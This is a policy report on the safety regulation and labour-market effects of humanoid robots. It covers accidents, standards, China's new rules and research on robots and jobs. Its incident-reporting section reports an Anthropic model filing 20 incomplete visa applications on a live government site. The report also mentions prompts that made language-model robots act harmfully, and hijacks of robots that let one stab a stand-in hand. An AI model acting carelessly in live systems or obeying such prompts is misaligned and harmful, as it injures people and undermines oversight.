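The informational risks are loss of privacy and misinformation. A robot that moves from room to room can record far more of a home or factory than a fixed camera can. Its maker may then train new models on the recordings without asking the people in them. A robot can also misidentify an object and act on the mistake, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence.

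The economic risks are lost jobs, wider inequality and the concentration of power among robot owners. The social risks are bias, distrust, unhealthy attachment to machines and unclear liability. Unclear liability is probably the most pressing of these for a factory, because different companies may build the robot's body, develop its AI model and install it.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concern physical safety, while security, standards and social effects get much less attention.

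### Injuries and near misses

The best-known accidents with humanoids happened at shows. In a case that became public in June 2026, a Unitree G1 performing a martial arts routine at an amusement park in Xinjiang hit a kindergarten boy in the stomach with a spinning kick when he leaned in. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that he escaped serious injury. In March, another G1 injured a child when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. At a sports event, a robot left its track and ran into a spectator.

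*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was working "as intended". That is plausible. The problem is that the robot was repeating a scripted move, as a welding arm does, and the organisers had let a crowd stand within its reach.

Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, which seems low for a spinning kick. Engineers' limits for robot contact with an adult worker allow about 110 newtons on the abdomen for a sustained squeeze, and twice that for a brief blow. A kick of the reported strength could therefore pass a workplace test and still hurt a small child.

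Other cases were near misses. In a video from May 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a stand began to flail and dragged the stand across the room while two people got out of its way. In August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and sprayed sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*). Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American maker Figure, alleged in a November 2025 lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

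Wheeled robots have already operated among the public for years. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed about three years after a delivery robot allegedly injured a 73-year-old Arizona State University employee in 2023. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, adds the case of a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot hit him and plans to sue Uber and a maker of autonomous vehicles. No court has yet decided either claim.

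### Security flaws in robots already sold

In 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found serious flaws in Unitree robots that customers already owned. In March they reported that the company's Go1 robot dogs came with an undocumented remote-access service that let an outsider watch the cameras and steer the robot. In September they showed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of several newer models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, and that an infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

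The same month, Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, reported that the G1 sent data about itself to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner.

The Go1's remote-access service is the closest documented match to the hidden "kill switch" that Evan Beard warned Congress about. It gave outsiders control, but nobody has shown that Unitree intended it for sabotage, and a forgotten support tool would look much the same.

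Koetsier (2026) reports in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* that a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand in a test presented at the IROS robotics conference. Researchers have also used prompts to make robots that run on language models carry out harmful acts.

A software security flaw, unlike a worn gear, is present in every robot that runs the same software, and an attacker could exploit it on all of them in one afternoon.

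### The record of factory arms

Ordinary industrial robots have done far more harm than humanoids, mainly because there are millions of them and they are strong. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with a Ford plant in Michigan where robots fetched parts from shelves. On 25 January 1979, one of them killed a worker, Robert Williams, in what is usually considered the first death caused by an industrial robot.

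*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, fewer than two a year. Most victims died when a fixed robot struck them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe-injury reports that American employers file. Fixed robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

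Many of these accidents happen while somebody is fixing the robot. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, describes a 63-year-old who adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell in 2018. The employee watched the robots run two cycles without trouble, stepped into one robot's area during the third, and died when the arm came down. Two other entries, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* and *Employee's Finger Is Amputated During Maintenance On Robot*, also involve people who were troubleshooting. In 2023, a robot at a South Korean vegetable-packing plant crushed a man who was inspecting it, apparently after misidentifying him as a box.

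Fences protect workers only while they stay outside, and humanoids may fail often enough that workers regularly have to go in. In the battery-factory example that China's industry ministry gave for its June 2026 campaign, ten robots that met the 99% success target would still fail about 24 times an hour. If a worker went in to fix each failure, someone would be approaching a robot in an unexpected state that often. Correcting the robot remotely would avoid most of that risk.

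Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, found about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers in American regions where robot use rose by one standard deviation more. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of injuries rising after AI-controlled robots arrived. Evidence from Amazon's warehouses fits both findings. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, estimated that warehouses with robots had severe injury rates about 40% lower and lesser injury rates 77% higher. A likely reason is that robots do more of the heavy carrying, while the people beside them repeat the same few movements faster.

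### Who counts the accidents

Nobody can calculate an injury rate for humanoids, because no public body counts the injuries or the hours the robots work. The case of the boy in Xinjiang became known because somebody filmed him.

American employers must tell the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, about a death within eight hours and about a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. The requirement doesn't cover near misses, lesser injuries or people who aren't employees, such as spectators and cyclists. Researchers have to search the written descriptions of accidents to find those involving robots. Chinese employers must also report workplace accidents to the local authorities, but that duty wasn't designed to cover park visitors either.

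Driverless cars are subject to better incident reporting than humanoid robots. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from July 2026. A car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo still had to report the crash under a federal standing order because the cyclist went to hospital. No such order would have applied if the bicycle had hit a humanoid robot instead.

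The United States is also starting to collect reports of incidents involving AI models. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, after an Anthropic model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. An official at the Department of War is designing the reporting process. It could plausibly cover a model that controls a robot, but it focuses on breaches and hacks at AI laboratories rather than on physical harm, such as an injury to a warehouse worker.

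### International standards

In 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the finished installation. The new edition is more explicit than the 2011 one about how reliable each safety function has to be. It also includes the contact-force limits that ISO had published separately, and adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could endanger people.

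Compliance with the standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The maker and the company that installs the robot usually check their own work, sometimes with help from a laboratory they hire. The standard suits a robot arm that makes known movements in a known place. It offers little guidance on machines that have to keep their balance, or on how to test a learned model.

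ISO is drafting a separate standard, 25785-1, for robots with "actively controlled stability", which is meant to deal with balance. It will cover only industrial workplaces, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home or an amusement park. While the standard is still a draft, makers can design robots around it but can't claim to comply with it.

Makers are already introducing humanoids designed to work near people without barriers, such as the Digit 5, which Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026 (Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026)). Earlier Digits had to stay behind walls, and Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argued that no one can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own enclosure. The Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people, and it stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Sitting down is a sensible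 answer to the balance problem, provided the robot detects the person in time.

Agility's robots have not worked long enough for their operating record alone to prove that they meet a common safety requirement. Important safety functions on an industrial robot commonly have to reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 46 per million hours. Showing a rate below one per million from experience alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. The record also comes from earlier models, which worked behind barriers.

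Engineers can calculate the reliability of an ordinary safety circuit from the failure rates of its parts, but no comparable calculation exists for a neural network that has to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet.

### Europe

The European Union has the strictest rules for selling robots. Under the Machinery Directive, a maker can't legally sell any machine there, including a humanoid, without declaring that it meets basic safety requirements. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and adds provisions on hacking, autonomous mobile machines and machine learning.

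For most robots, the maker will still do the conformity assessment itself, but an outside body must take part when a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that a company trains once and then freezes. If it does, Agility may be an early case, because the company plans to expand in Europe in early 2027 with a robot that relies on AI to avoid people.

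A maker can stay out of this category by using a conventional laser scanner for the safety function, and the learned model that moves the arms would then need no outside check. That is reasonable if the scanner always stops the robot before anyone comes within reach, but a robot that stops whenever someone comes near can't work beside people.

National authorities police products after sale, mostly by following up complaints and making spot checks. Software-based safety systems must keep data on their safety decisions for a year, and the authorities will be able to request it.

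The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as reporting serious incidents. For AI in machinery, these duties were due to take effect in August 2027, and they cover only products that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, while machine builders lobbied for their products to fall under the machinery rules alone. Perlo and colleagues had already called the overlap between the two laws confusing. Whatever is decided, these duties will not apply to a robot that a factory installs in 2026.

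Two lesser-known EU laws may matter sooner. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and its full security requirements apply from December 2027. New liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a company can be liable for a defect introduced by an update.

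### The United States, Japan and South Korea

No American agency has to approve a robot for safety before it goes on sale. Instead, OSHA enforces general duties on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, guard dangerous machines and cut the power before maintenance. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its inspectors can use the American version of ISO 10218 as evidence of what a careful employer should have known.

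The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees home robots. Companies must promptly report dangerous defects to the commission, which can seek a recall. An injured person can also sue the maker. These measures mainly work after someone has been hurt, and the Arizona case shows how long the process can take. The ban on new foreign mobile robots that took effect in July 2026 applies before sale, but it depends on where a robot comes from, so it would not stop the sale of an American humanoid that is prone to falling on people.

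Japan and South Korea require more safety measures before robots are put to use. Japanese employers must fence off robots with motors above 80 watts unless a risk assessment shows that people can safely work nearby. Since November 2023, South Korea has allowed delivery robots on pavements if they have passed a safety certification. The certification directly checks one kind of mobile robot that operates among the public, where most of the reported humanoid injuries happened.

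### China's new rules

The Chinese government did much of its rule-making on humanoids in the second half of 2026. In August the industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects from capability tests to safety and ethics (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The draft also covers social impact assessments and proposes a unique identifier for each robot, which would make it much easier to trace a machine after an accident. The plan sets out work for committees and places no obligations on manufacturers or users.

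In October the market regulator announced the first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, handling and simulated testing. RFID世界网, a trade site, describes all six as recommended standards, so companies don't have to follow them. Unitree, UBTech and Xiaomi's robotics unit helped write the one on perception (Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026)).

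E Lei, whose state-backed robot centre in Beijing led the drafting of the part on motion control, explained the numbers to Beijing Daily:

- A robot should move no faster than 0.5 metres a second when it is close to people, about half of an adult's strolling pace.
- It must update its sense of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds.
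- With one arm, it must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects and 85% of attempts with soft or fragile ones.
- It must be able to walk steadily at 1 metre a second or more on flat ground without a load.

Most of these measure performance. E describes them as minimum requirements, and they should help buyers compare products. But a robot could meet the standard and still drop one rigid object in ten, which matters far more when it is handling car batteries than cardboard boxes.

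The speed limit is the clearest protection for people, but it addresses slow collisions, which are less dangerous to someone standing nearby than the robot falling over. A humanoid of average size, 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres tall, has about 8 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at half a metre a second. If it topples, it releases roughly 530 joules, more than 60 times as much, and its head hits the floor at almost 7 metres a second. The figures for the fall treat the robot as a uniform rod that makes no attempt to catch itself.

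Securities Times reports that work has also begun on drafting a separate series of national test methods. Until those methods exist, two laboratories could reach different results for the same robot.

On 30 November the science ministry issued ethics guidelines for the development of intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) summarises them in English. A robot must carry a clear sign that it is a robot. People must be able to step in, take control, and pause, adjust or end what it is doing. According to a longer Xinhua report in Chinese, if a robot keeps learning, its developers must set limits on what it may decide alone and mark the points at which a person has to confirm. Developers must also avoid making a robot that encourages emotional attachment to keep people using it.

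The guidelines deal with learned models more directly than ISO 10218 does. Under the guidelines, developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major update, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting, Science and Technology Daily reports. This answers the objection that test results are of little use once a robot's software has changed. Gong Ke, a member of the committee that wrote the guidelines, said the extra care is needed because a misjudgement in software can often be undone, but a robot may already have acted on it.

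The guidelines are not binding on their own. The committee offers them to research institutions and scientists "for reference", according to People's Daily, and relies on developers and their ethics committees to apply them. Those ethics committees have some authority, because a 2023 Chinese regulation already requires an ethics review, with a second opinion from outside experts, for highly autonomous decision systems in settings that are risky for people. But the guidelines concern research and development, so they are not aimed mainly at factory managers who buy finished robots. They also don't set up a register of accidents.

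The right to end a robot's actions also leaves open how a humanoid should stop. Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall. A useful rule would specify the position the robot has to reach, such as sitting or kneeling, and how many seconds it has to get there.

On 2 December China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethics (工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026)). Xinhua reports that the ethics standard would require continuous notice that the machine is a robot, a single control that switches off its emotional mode, the user's confirmation before intimate contact and an identity code that nobody can alter. If adopted, the standards would be binding, because Chinese law forbids companies to make, import or sell products that break a mandatory standard.

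So far the ministry is only asking whether it should write the standards, and it gave the public one week, from 3 to 9 December, to comment. Writing them and giving makers time to adapt will probably take until 2028.

### Set against the deadline

The table shows which of these rules will apply by the end of 2026, the deadline of China's June campaign.

| Rule | When it applies | Binding | Who checks | Main omission |
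|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, new edition | Since 2025 | Only through a law or contract | Maker and installer | Balance, learned models |
| ISO draft for balancing robots | No date yet | No | Nobody yet | Homes and public places |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes | Maker, sometimes an outside body | Learned models with no safety role |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | August 2027 at the earliest | Yes | Outside body and national authorities | Most robots |
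| US workplace law | Now | Yes, in general terms | OSHA | Anything specific to robots |
| China's six standards | 1 April 2027 | No | No compulsory check | Accident reporting |
| China's ethics guidelines | Since 30 November 2026 | No | Developers, ethics committees | Robots already at work |
| China's nine mandatory standards | Probably 2028 | Yes, once in force | Market regulators | Not yet written |
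| China's 100 standards | By 2028 | Mostly undecided | Undecided | Not yet written |

Safety rules are lagging behind deployment. No binding Chinese rule written for humanoids will be in force when the campaign ends, and the voluntary standards will arrive three months after that. The first of the two reported injuries to children happened in March. The ministry's December proposal is still too preliminary to count as a response under Shaoshan Liu's definition of governance lag.

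The lag in safety rules has done little damage so far. Probably only a few thousand humanoids do steady industrial work in China, many of them in trials with engineers standing by, and general workplace safety law covers those sites. The reported injuries were minor and happened at parks and festivals. Those settings have little to do with the campaign's deadline, and most robot standards don't cover them.

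Safety rules lag further behind deployment in China than in Europe, because the EU already has a binding law that applies to every humanoid on sale and will tighten it in January 2027. Like China, the United States has no rule specific to humanoids, and its federal government has proposed nothing like the nine mandatory standards. The two countries' rules are about equally limited, but China has far more humanoids, so the lack of a specific rule exposes more people there.

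Chinese ministries can write standards quickly when they want to promote robot sales. In June, Xinhua described the lack of standards as a bottleneck for humanoids in electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points. The proposed standard was meant to help operators who are afraid to use the machines. A safety rule that reassures buyers speeds up deployment, so the industry ministry has a strong reason to finish it. The ministry has less reason to hurry with rules that could embarrass makers, such as a requirement to keep a public record of accidents.

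Such a record would soon be valuable. Ten thousand humanoids working eight hours a day would complete three million hours in 38 days, a total that Agility's robots are still far from reaching. If the ministries added injuries, falls and emergency stops to the form each campaign site already uses to report its robots, they could learn within months whether the machines are safe enough to work without a fence.

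## What robots do to jobs, and how that feeds back on policy

Industrial robots eliminate some jobs and create others, and the balance has differed between countries. In the United States, they reduced employment and wages. In Germany, factories lost jobs, but service firms added about as many. In China, workers in cities more exposed to robots were more likely to lose their jobs, at least in the short run. Fear of unemployment has not visibly slowed China's promotion of robots, although Chinese courts have begun to limit how companies dismiss workers whom machines can replace.

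### Displacement and new demand

Suppose a factory employs 100 people and robots take over the tasks of 20. If output stays the same, the factory needs only 80 people. Economists call this job loss the displacement effect. But robots also lower costs, so the factory can cut its price, sell more and hire people for the tasks that robots can't do, while its customers have more money to spend elsewhere. This is the productivity effect. To get back to 100 workers through its own sales alone, the factory would have to raise output by a quarter.

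Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, put the two effects into a model. Leaving out a term for how extra income changes people's willingness to work, it comes to:

*change in employment = exposure to robots × (b × π − a)*

Here *a* is the strength of the displacement effect, *b* is the strength of the productivity effect, and π is the share of a job's cost that a company saves by replacing a worker with a robot. If a job costs 80,000 yuan a year with a worker and 76,000 with a robot, π is 5%. If the robot brought the cost down to 40,000 yuan, π would be 50% and the productivity effect would be ten times as large. The displacement is the same in both cases, so robots that are barely cheaper than workers do the most harm to employment.

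This matters for subsidies, though the model doesn't include them. A subsidy changes a company's decision only when the robot would not have paid for itself without it. Such robots save little in real terms, and taxpayers cover the shortfall. The jobs they displace are therefore less likely to come back through new demand than jobs displaced by robots that companies would have bought anyway.

### Comparing regions

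National employment figures mix the effect of robots with those of trade, recessions and everything else, so economists compare regions within a country. They rarely know how many robots each region has, and estimate it from the region's industries:

1. They record what share of each region's workers each industry employed before robots became common.
2. They multiply each share by the number of robots that the industry added nationally per thousand workers.
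3. They add up the results to get the region's exposure. If car makers added 20 robots per thousand workers, a town with 30% of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 6 from that industry, and a town with 5% has an exposure of 1.
4. They test whether employment and pay grew more slowly in the more exposed regions, after adjusting for other differences.

An industry might also buy robots because of a local shock that affects its workers directly, such as a strike. To reduce this problem, researchers predict an industry's robot use from robot use in the same industry in other countries. This works only if the shock did not also hit the industry in those countries.

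*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to Germany, and *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) adapted it to China.

| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 | 2010–2016 |
| Comparison | Local labour markets | 402 regions | 7,098 workers, followed over time |
| Unit of exposure | One robot per 1,000 workers | One robot per 1,000 workers | One standard deviation |
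| Employment | Down 0.39 percentage points | No significant change | Down 5.4 percentage points |
| Pay | Down 0.77% | Average earnings hardly changed | Hourly pay down 7.8%, annual pay not significantly changed |

The Chinese and American figures can't be compared directly because their units differ, although the Chinese ones look far worse. A standard deviation measures how much exposure varied between cities and years, so the table does not give a loss per robot for all three countries.

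In the United States, each extra robot eliminated about six jobs in the area around it. Some of the lost jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, because people who lose factory wages spend less. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a smaller national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, because other parts of the country gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. The local estimate is more reliable, since the national one depends on their model of trade between regions. They also found that the exposed areas had not followed different trends from other areas between 1970 and 1990, and that other kinds of machinery did not have the same effect.

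Germany added about 4.6 robots per thousand workers in the average region, compared with roughly one in the United States. The main estimate is that each robot added 0.7 jobs, with a margin of error from a loss of about three to a gain of about four. Even a loss of three would be much smaller than the local loss in the United States. Robots accounted for the loss of roughly 275,000 German factory jobs over the two decades, or 23% of the fall in manufacturing employment, but businesses that provide services to other companies added enough jobs to offset this.

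Most German factory workers stayed with their employer and moved to new tasks, often for better pay. Those who had to leave lost earnings that they did not easily recover. The main burden fell on young people who would once have started in a factory. They began their careers in services instead, or went to university rather than into vocational training.

In China, most people who lost work because of robots became unemployed, and a smaller number may have left the labour force. Those who stayed in work earned less per hour but worked 8% more hours, which kept their annual pay about level. Employment fell by 7.2 percentage points among people with a middle school education or less, but Giuntella and colleagues found no significant effect among those with at least a three-year college degree. Workers aged 45 to 59 lost more than younger ones, and some retired early. The pay results are less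 certain than the employment results because the pay data end in 2014, are self-reported, and come from a much smaller sample in which foreign robot data predict Chinese exposure to robots less well.

### Why the countries differ

Labour institutions are part of the explanation. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement of factory workers in Germany was concentrated in regions with weaker unions. Companies that can't easily dismiss workers have a reason to retrain them.

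The number of years each study covers probably matters too. New service jobs take years to appear, and the Chinese data cover only six years. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the American data cover 17 years and still show a loss.

Low wages may also have made the Chinese results worse, because replacing a low-paid worker with a robot saves little money and so weakens the productivity effect. Finally, the Chinese study follows only people who already had a wage job outside farming in 2010. It would miss a teenager who later found work at a growing factory, while a count of all jobs in the region would include her. No study has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

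### What newer Chinese studies add

Chinese economists disagree on whether robots raise or lower employment. *国内外工业机器人应用对制造业就业的影响分析* (Lin and Li, 2023) compares robots in China and abroad and finds that Chinese robots raised local factory employment. *工业机器人如何重塑中国就业结构？* (Dong, Pan and Chi, 2022) uses the same household survey as Giuntella and colleagues but finds no significant rise in factory unemployment. It estimates that robots explain about an eighth of the decline in manufacturing employment relative to services between 2013 and 2017.

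Yan, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *机器人应用、城镇失业与工会的缓解作用*, studied urban unemployment and the role of unions from 2008 to 2022. In their main estimate, doubling a city's robot density raises its unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, from an average of about 3.1%. When they use foreign robot data to isolate improvements in technology, the effect is about 0.24 points. Unemployment rises more among low-skilled people, those over 35, women and employees of private companies. Giuntella and colleagues, however, found larger job losses among men, so the evidence is mixed on whether robots affect men or women more.

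China's robot stock grew about two and a half times between 2020 and 2025. If these estimates still held, that would have added between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points to urban unemployment. This fits reasonably well with an earlier forecast by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, that robots would not destroy a "significant" number of jobs in the five years from 2021, as reported by the South China Morning Post. But the study's unemployment rate counts only people who register as unemployed, and many migrants go home or take casual work instead.

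Robots also affect where people work. Liu Dongsheng and Wang Yongzhong (2025), in *机器人应用对就业转移的影响*, found that robots in a worker's home province make the worker more likely to return from another province, especially if they have low or medium skills. They attribute this to smaller gaps in income and industry between regions. In cities where land and other resources are scarce, robots bring fewer workers back and push more out.

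The IFR's old robot density figures for China, which left out most factory workers, do not undermine the main results, because Giuntella and colleagues divided the number of robots by workers in the 2000 census, and Yan and colleagues used the 2008 economic census. Even a wrong total would have mattered little. Giuntella's team measured exposure in standard deviations and Yan's used logarithms, so tripling every city's density leaves the estimated effect unchanged either way, though an error that varied between industries would be more serious.

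Liu quotes the IFR's old averages for the world and Asia, but his argument about governance lag does not depend on them.

### From factory arms to embodied AI

All of these studies measure industrial robots, most of them fixed arms. They apply to embodied AI only by analogy, and its effects on jobs could be larger or smaller than those measured here.

The losses could be much smaller for now. If 5,000 humanoids were doing steady work in Chinese factories, and each eliminated six jobs, as American robots did, the total loss would be 30,000 jobs in an industry with more than 100 million workers. Many of today's humanoids also need people to supervise them.

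General-purpose robots could reduce employment more than welding arms do, because they could also take the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Job losses in German factories did not raise total unemployment, because service firms were hiring for work that machines could not yet do. If robots could clean offices, stock shelves and deliver parcels while also taking over factory work, fewer of those service jobs would be available. Software could also take some office jobs.

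### The claim about 70 percent of factory jobs

MERICS refers to estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs. Its endnote cites *Social security issues highlighted* (Chen, 2025), a China Daily article about pensions. In the article, Zheng Gongcheng, president of the China Association of Social Security, discusses what would happen to displaced workers' benefits if automation replaced 70% of manufacturing jobs. The article calls this plausible but gives no date or calculation. The endnote also cites a study of American occupations by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne.

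The 70% figure is therefore an assumption in an argument about welfare. Giuntella and colleagues cite a separate estimate that 77% of Chinese jobs are highly susceptible to automation, but that estimate covers what machines might be able to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that such estimates leave out how other industries and occupations respond.

China is far from this scenario. If it has 105 million manufacturing employees, 70% is about 74 million. At six jobs per robot, replacing them would take about 12 million robots, more than five times as many as China has now.

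### Labour shortages and unemployment at once

For now, the shortage of workers shapes Chinese robot policy more than the fear of unemployment does. Zuo reported in the South China Morning Post in 2025 that analysts believed robots were helping to offset the shrinking workforce. China's population had fallen by 1.39 million the year before.

Youth unemployment is about 17%, but unemployed graduates do not fill vacancies for welders. MERICS also reports a shortage of 5 million people with AI skills. Officials can therefore promote robots as a solution to the shortage of factory workers while admitting that many young people can't find suitable work. That position becomes harder to defend if Chinese factories adjust as German ones did, by keeping older workers and hiring fewer young ones.

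China also has nearly 300 million migrant workers, many in insecure jobs with little or no social insurance. Household registration, known as hukou, ties many public services to a person's home district. Yan and colleagues found that robots raised unemployment more clearly in cities where migrants struggle to get local registration.

In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai Fang, one of China's leading labour economists, proposes better welfare and reform of household registration. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), an article on social security in the age of AI, he also calls for the state to shift spending from physical investment towards people. MERICS doubts this will happen because Xi Jinping's government has no intention of building a welfare state.

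Official documents have started to acknowledge the risk to jobs. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan called for early warning of job losses and a response to the effects of new technology on employment. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was preparing a policy document on AI and jobs. MERICS sees signs in the plan itself that the government is paying more attention to the problem. These statements concern help for workers and better monitoring and do not limit how many robots a company may install.

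Workers may not want the help on offer. Wu's *数字制造时代的社会保障政策偏好* (2026), a study of nearly 9,000 factory workers in Guangdong, found that those who felt more at risk of replacement wanted more unemployment benefit and less training. Wu attributes this to short-sightedness, but it could also be a sensible choice for a 50-year-old who doubts that a course will lead to a job.

### Who pays when the payroll shrinks

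Robots weaken the welfare system that displaced workers need, because employers and employees fund it through payroll contributions. When a factory replaces 100 workers with robots, it stops making monthly contributions for them. Lin, Zeng and Xiang (2024), in *机器人兴起对地区养老保险收入的影响*, a study of regional pension income, estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot use cuts the income of a province's pension fund for urban employees by about 10%, and the number of people paying in by almost the same proportion.

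Zheng suggests a levy on the productivity gains from robots. If the levy were 10,000 yuan a year, roughly an employer's annual pension contribution for a comparable worker, the humanoid that costs 300,000 yuan and saves 80,000 a year would pay for itself in 4.3 years instead of 3.8. That would cancel the effect of a purchase subsidy of about 12%. A government that adopted both would be subsidizing robot purchases while taxing their use. It might still want both if the subsidy supported new technology and the levy paid for pensions.

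### What the courts have limited

Chinese courts and arbitrators have moved faster than the ministries. On 28 April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case of Zhou, a technology worker who checked AI-written sentences. His company automated the work, offered him a lower position, and dismissed him when he refused it. Fortune (2026) reports that the court ruled the dismissal illegal because the company was not shrinking or in difficulty, and automation had not made it "impossible to continue the employment contract".

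The last point depends on a rule in Chinese labour law that allows dismissal after a major change in objective circumstances. A Beijing arbitration panel had already rejected that defence in a case published in December 2025. The employee had collected map data by hand from 2009 until his employer automated the work in 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The panel treated that change as the company's own choice and awarded him compensation. Caixin Global (2026) summarises the result as a duty to retrain workers or reassign them on reasonable terms. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) quotes a lawyer who says companies that gain from AI must also accept social responsibilities.

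OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that legal scholars welcomed the Hangzhou ruling as reassurance while the leadership wants industries to adopt AI widely. The ruling protects workers less than that suggests, because both cases concern software and published model cases guide other Chinese courts without strictly binding them. A factory that cuts at least 20 jobs may also be able to do so legally, since the law allows mass layoffs after major technological innovation if the company has first tried to change the workers' contracts and followed the required procedure.

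The rulings also do not protect an agency worker whose assignment ends, a migrant without a contract or a graduate whom the factory never hires. Because the rulings make it more expensive to replace existing staff, companies may wait for people to leave, which might not take long given the high turnover in Chinese factories.

### Unions and voters elsewhere

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea said that no humanoid robot could enter the company's workplaces without an agreement between labour and management. Hyundai had just announced plans to use Atlas, the humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the American state of Georgia from 2028. President Lee Jae-myung responded that society could not avoid the change and would have to adapt. Since March 2026, South Korean law has given unions more room to strike over business decisions that affect working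 conditions.

In Germany, companies that make major changes to a plant must negotiate with the works council, which employees elect to represent them. These negotiations usually affect who keeps a job and on what terms, but they have not kept robots out. Germany and South Korea both have strong industrial unions and more robots per worker than the United States. High wages, which unions help secure, may even encourage companies to automate.

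American dockworkers have gone further than most workers in resisting automation. After a strike in October 2024, they won a six-year contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of ports on the East and Gulf coasts. Donald Trump publicly supported them. Robots may also have helped him politically. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that areas with more exposure to robots moved further towards Trump in the 2016 election. As president, however, he has focused his robot policy on imports and American production rather than on slowing automation.

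China has no competitive national elections or independent unions through which workers could apply this kind of pressure. Official unions represent employees but also carry out government policy and help management. Yan and colleagues found that larger union membership reduced the effect of robots on unemployment for older workers and employees of private companies, but not significantly for workers as a whole. Union membership helped more when it included more low-skilled and private-sector workers.

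Cheng and colleagues, in a blog post for the London School of Economics, suggest that weak unions and high voluntary turnover help explain why Chinese workers have tolerated robots. Workers who expect to leave within a year have little reason to fight over the job. That tolerance could fade if there are fewer factories to move to. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the long-run consequences may differ from those so far.

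## What rivalry in robots does to international safety agreements

Governments can agree about robots in three ways: they can write voluntary technical standards together, adopt the same product-safety rules, or limit dangerous and military machines. Governments that adopt the same safety rules may also recognise each other's approvals, so that a machine approved in one country can be sold in another. By December 2026, dozens of countries were writing robot standards together and had adopted a common rule for driverless vehicles, but they had not agreed on any limit on autonomous weapons.

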